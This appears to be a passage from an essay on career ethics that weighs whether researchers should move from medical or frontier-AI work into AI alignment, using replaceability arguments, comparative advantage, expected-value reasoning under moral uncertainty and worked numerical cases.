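80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives three replies to people who excuse harmful work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. First, AI companies pay high salaries and hire fast, which suggests that they are short of talent, so another good engineer speeds up the company. Second, a job offer is some evidence that the engineer would do the work better than the next candidate, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. Third, there is a strong common-sense case against doing harm oneself, even if it would happen anyway. The nonprofit's 2015 article compares doing such harm to shooting someone just before a hitman does.

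MacAskill disagrees with part of this. He imagines Sophie working as an engineer for a petrochemical company so that she can give most of her salary to charity. If she causes no more pollution than whoever would otherwise have had the job, nobody is worse off and the people she gives to are better off. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis to earn the money that saved 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran them less efficiently than someone else would have.

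This defence works only for someone who does no more harm than her replacement would, or who does enough good elsewhere to outweigh the extra harm. A frontier company hires the engineer it expects to make the most progress. If that progress is harmful, she probably does more harm than the next candidate would have. She could avoid this by deliberately working slowly, but her manager would notice.

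Companies can use the same excuse. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, although he thinks technology of this kind has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He doesn't believe that the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it, and he thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway. If every company reasons like this, they may all build something that each would prefer nobody built. Carlsmith's solution in principle is coordination and enforcement to stop anyone building it until people know far better how to do so safely.

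Jacob Coxon chose to leave after three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon accused both companies in September 2026 of racing towards superintelligence. Anthropic can hire someone else to do his research, but a replacement would not have written the posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Few resignations get this much attention, so most people who leave should not expect it.

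### Duties and values that might outweigh the move

A researcher may have duties to particular people. If she has enrolled patients in a trial, she should finish it or hand it over properly. If her family depends on her salary, she may have to turn down a badly paid job. These duties usually delay a move or narrow her choice of employers, but they seldom rule out alignment research for good.

Integrity can be a stronger reason. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who is offered a job making chemical weapons, which he deeply opposes. If he refuses, someone keener will take the job and make more of them. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill grants this but replies that many people have no such commitment, and that some who do are mistaken about what it requires. For example, Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but used the money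 to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill considers this an act of high integrity.

Integrity can be a reason to turn down some alignment jobs, because many are at companies that build frontier models. In a 2026 letter, Bengio urges people who put safety first to leave such companies. Someone who agrees can still do alignment research at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute, though perhaps with less access to the newest models.

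The conclusion that she "should" move can also mean either that moving would do the most good or that she is obliged to move. MacAskill asks only which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, and leaves open whether she is obliged to choose it. Few people think anyone must marry whoever would make them most useful to the world, and a career is nearly as central to a life as a marriage. A researcher can accept that moving would do the most good without accepting that it would be wrong to stay.

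### Two researchers and two jobs

Personal fit affects the choice through **comparative advantage**, which a person has in the job where she gives up least by doing it, compared with other people. Suppose Dina and Emil would save these numbers of lives over a career:

| | Medical AI | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Dina | 100 | 200 |
| Emil | 20 | 150 |

Dina is better than Emil at both jobs, and she does more good in alignment than in medicine. But if each field has only one opening, she should take the medical job. She and Emil then save 250 lives between them, compared with 220 if they swapped jobs. This is because Dina gives up two lives in alignment for each life she saves in medicine, while Emil would give up seven and a half.

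If alignment has two openings, Dina and Emil should both go there and save 350. Comparative advantage therefore matters most when posts are scarce, as fellowships are. To apply it, Dina needs to know roughly how good she and Emil would be at work they haven't tried. A three-month project would give her better evidence than her marks or her enthusiasm.

### Deciding while unsure about facts and values

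The therapy estimate of 17 lives per person covers a single project, so it needs adjusting before we compare careers. Someone with five such successes would save 85 lives over a career. But most drug candidates fail, so five projects that each began just before phase 1 would save only about five lives on average.

When a researcher is unsure about the facts, the usual rule is to choose the job that saves the most lives in expectation. If she thinks an alignment career has a 99% chance of saving 20 lives and a 1% chance of saving 10,000, she expects it to save about 120, which is more than 85.

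Uncertainty about values is harder to deal with. Suppose another researcher expects to save 85 lives in medicine and 40 in alignment, counting only people alive today. She gives the person-affecting view 90% probability and the impersonal view 10%. If survival would lead to 100 times as many good lives as there are people now, her alignment work is worth about 4,000 lives on the impersonal view.

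**Maximising expected value** treats uncertainty about moral views like uncertainty about facts. Alignment scores 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 4,000, or about 440, and medicine scores 85, so she should choose alignment even though she is fairly confident in a view that favours medicine. A credence of just over 1% in the impersonal view would be enough to favour alignment. The best-known objection is that an unlikely view can determine every decision if the stakes are high enough on that view. The rule also assumes that a life counts for the same amount on both views, and neither view can establish this by itself.

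**Dividing effort** means splitting her time between the views in proportion to her confidence in each. She would spend 18 years of a 20-year career on medicine and two on alignment. The main problem with this rule is that it ignores how much is at stake under each view. It is also wasteful for one person, because she would leave alignment just as she was becoming useful. It makes more sense for a foundation, which can pay different people to specialise.

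In the **moral parliament**, an idea of Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, each view gets delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and the delegates bargain. The 90 delegates for the person-affecting view want her to stay in medicine. The ten for the impersonal view care mainly about extinction, so they might agree to that if she gave a tenth of her income to alignment and refused projects that speed up general models. But nobody has settled the rules for this bargaining. In a simple majority vote, the 90 could ignore the ten. Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning matched its share of the votes, which gives small groups something to trade.

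The three cases below count only people now alive. They also assume that each researcher gives the estimate of 10,000 lives a 10% chance of being right and the estimate of 20 lives a 90% chance, which makes an alignment career worth about 1,000 lives in expectation.

### A medical-imaging researcher without frontier skills

She builds software that finds tumours in scans, and has never trained a language model. Suppose her tools do as much good as the therapy, saving 85 lives over her career, and that if she left, her replacement would make up half of the loss. Her leaving would then mean about 42 fewer lives saved.

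She would start as a beginner in alignment. Suppose she achieves a tenth as much as a typical newcomer, and there is a one in ten chance that hiring her enlarges the field instead of displacing an equally good candidate. Her move would then save an expected ten lives (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), so she should stay.

The result depends heavily on the second candidate. If an alignment group would otherwise leave the post empty, she would save 100 lives there and should take it. She should also reconsider if a trial showed that her software finds more tumours but doesn't prevent deaths.

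She can help alignment by donating to it instead of joining the field. If she earns $200,000 and gives away a tenth, her donations cover about a twentieth of the $425,000 cost of an alignment researcher. Over a career, I estimate that those donations would save nearly 50 lives, more than she would save by moving into alignment herself. MacAskill makes a similar point about Sophie, whose replacement in a well-paid job would be unlikely to donate much. The estimate falls if alignment soon has money for more researchers than its supervisors can take on.

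### An engineer who speeds up general models and cites future cures

Suppose 5,000 people build a general model that brings ten therapies forward by a month. That saves about 83,000 lives, or 17 per person, and five such successes over a career would again make 85. If each time a rival company's model would have had the same effect a week later, each person's career total falls to about 20.

Her skills are useful in alignment. She would save about 1,000 lives if her move added a researcher to the field, and 100 if she took a job from the second candidate and achieved a tenth more than that person would have. On these figures she should move, even before counting any harm from making dangerous systems arrive sooner.

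She can't justify staying by saying both that her work will bring cures and that someone else would do it anyway. If another engineer would finish it a week later, her work brings the cures and the danger forward by only a week. Carlsmith's argument also counts against staying, because he thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't yet justify the risk.

Radical life extension could reverse this conclusion. Suppose a safe launch of superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, and the launch carries a 5% risk that falls by a tenth with each year of safety work. Bringing the launch forward by about nine hours would then help people now alive as much as an alignment career would on the hopeful estimate, even after subtracting the safety work lost. If waiting didn't lower the risk, less than two hours would be enough, and some engineers might speed up the launch by that much. But if the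 risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, waiting about ten years would be best for people now alive, so speeding up the launch would hurt them. Her choice therefore depends mainly on how dangerous she thinks the launch would be. If she were certain of the sceptical estimate of 20 lives, she might as well stay.

If she wants to work toward cures, she could also help hospitals and laboratories use existing models. 80,000 Hours thinks that training ever larger models does the most to speed up transformative AI, and that building applications does less.

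### An alignment researcher who doubts the field's progress

She has worked on alignment for six years and thinks little of it would help with a superhuman system. If the risk is 5% and the field removes a tenth of it, an additional researcher saves about 10,000 lives over a career. That falls to 1,000 if the field removes a hundredth of the risk, and to 100 if it removes a thousandth. Even 100 is slightly more than the 85 lives saved in a successful medical career, which she would have to start as a beginner.

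On these numbers, if she puts the risk at 5%, she should stay unless she thinks the field removes less than about a thousandth of it. At 0.5%, she should consider leaving if she thinks the field removes less than about a hundredth.

Her doubts may also be about her own project. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams that study the inner workings of models both stopped trying to explain neural networks completely and moved to more practical work, without leaving alignment. Someone who has learned which methods fail may be unusually good at choosing the next one. After six years she may also be able to supervise others, which would make her harder to replace than most newcomers.

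The opposite follows if she thinks the field does harm, for example because companies release dangerous systems when weak monitors find nothing wrong. Believing that the risk is large would then be a reason to leave the field, or to spend her time showing that the monitors don't work.

### When motives matter

Suppose two researchers each prevent 50 deaths, one out of concern for patients and the other to win a prize. The patients are equally well off. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would say that both did equally well. Immanuel Kant thought an act had moral worth only if the person did it from duty. One can accept part of each view, because what to do is a separate question from how much to admire the person who does it.

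Motives affect how long someone keeps working without knowing the results. An alignment researcher will probably never know whether she prevented a catastrophe. If she needs visible results and leaves five years into a planned 20, she may contribute a quarter of what she expected, or less, since people usually do their best work after they have learned the job. MacAskill warns that people burn out in jobs they hate, even when they took them for good reasons. Someone who enjoys the puzzles may last longer than someone who works from duty and dislikes the work.

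Good motives can also distort judgement. For *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Predicts Interest in High-Impact, Long-Term Oriented Careers*, Law, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 916 working adults. Those who gave future generations the same moral weight as people alive today thought their careers did more for future society, but outside raters did not confirm this. The raters were guessing too, so they may have been wrong. In a further experiment with 816 people, a thought experiment raised concern for future generations but did not change career-related behaviour.

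Pay and colleagues can have the same effect. 80,000 Hours warns that people at frontier companies may come to take the risks less seriously because those around them do, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic and admits they could bias him. He plans to arrange his finances so he can afford to leave or see the shares lose value. Alignment researchers outside the companies also face social pressure, since they could lose friends and grants if they doubted the danger.

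MacAskill suggests that people who fear a well-paid job will corrupt them should announce publicly what they intend to donate, so that backing out would be embarrassing. Before accepting a post, a researcher could similarly tell a friend outside the field what evidence would make her quit and when she will next check for it.
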